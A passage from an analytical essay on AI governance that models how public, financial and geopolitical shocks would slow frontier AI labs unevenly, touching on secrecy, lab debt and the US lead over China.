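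Outside shocks may worsen the imbalance because they tend to hit the more visible developers. Suppose two labs progress at the same speed when not halted, with the same assumptions as before (a hazard of 5% a month, halts of six months and an exponent of 1). If one publishes everything and the other hides four fifths of its progress, the secretive lab faces a fifth of the hazard. Its average speed is 0.94, compared with 0.77 for the open lab, so it moves about 23% faster because it provokes fewer reactions. Anthropic's experience in June 2026, after it had publicised Mythos's hacking skills, is consistent with this.

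Financial shocks are fairer in this respect. They fall hardest on companies that borrowed heavily to grow, such as CoreWeave, and spare those with steady profits. A credit crunch slows the most reckless developers most if they are also the most indebted, but debt is a poor measure of recklessness because a cautious lab also needs borrowed chips to stay at the frontier. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered into compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. A lab with commitments that large would find it hard to respond to a crash by slowing down, because it needs the revenue from its next model.

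A shock that slows the leading country also slows the follower, which then has less to copy. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted. A six-month shock that hit only American labs would therefore use up about half of that year. Officials who saw the lead shrinking would face pressure to lift any restriction that caused the delay. Even the AI Futures Project's plan for slowing American AI assumes that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.
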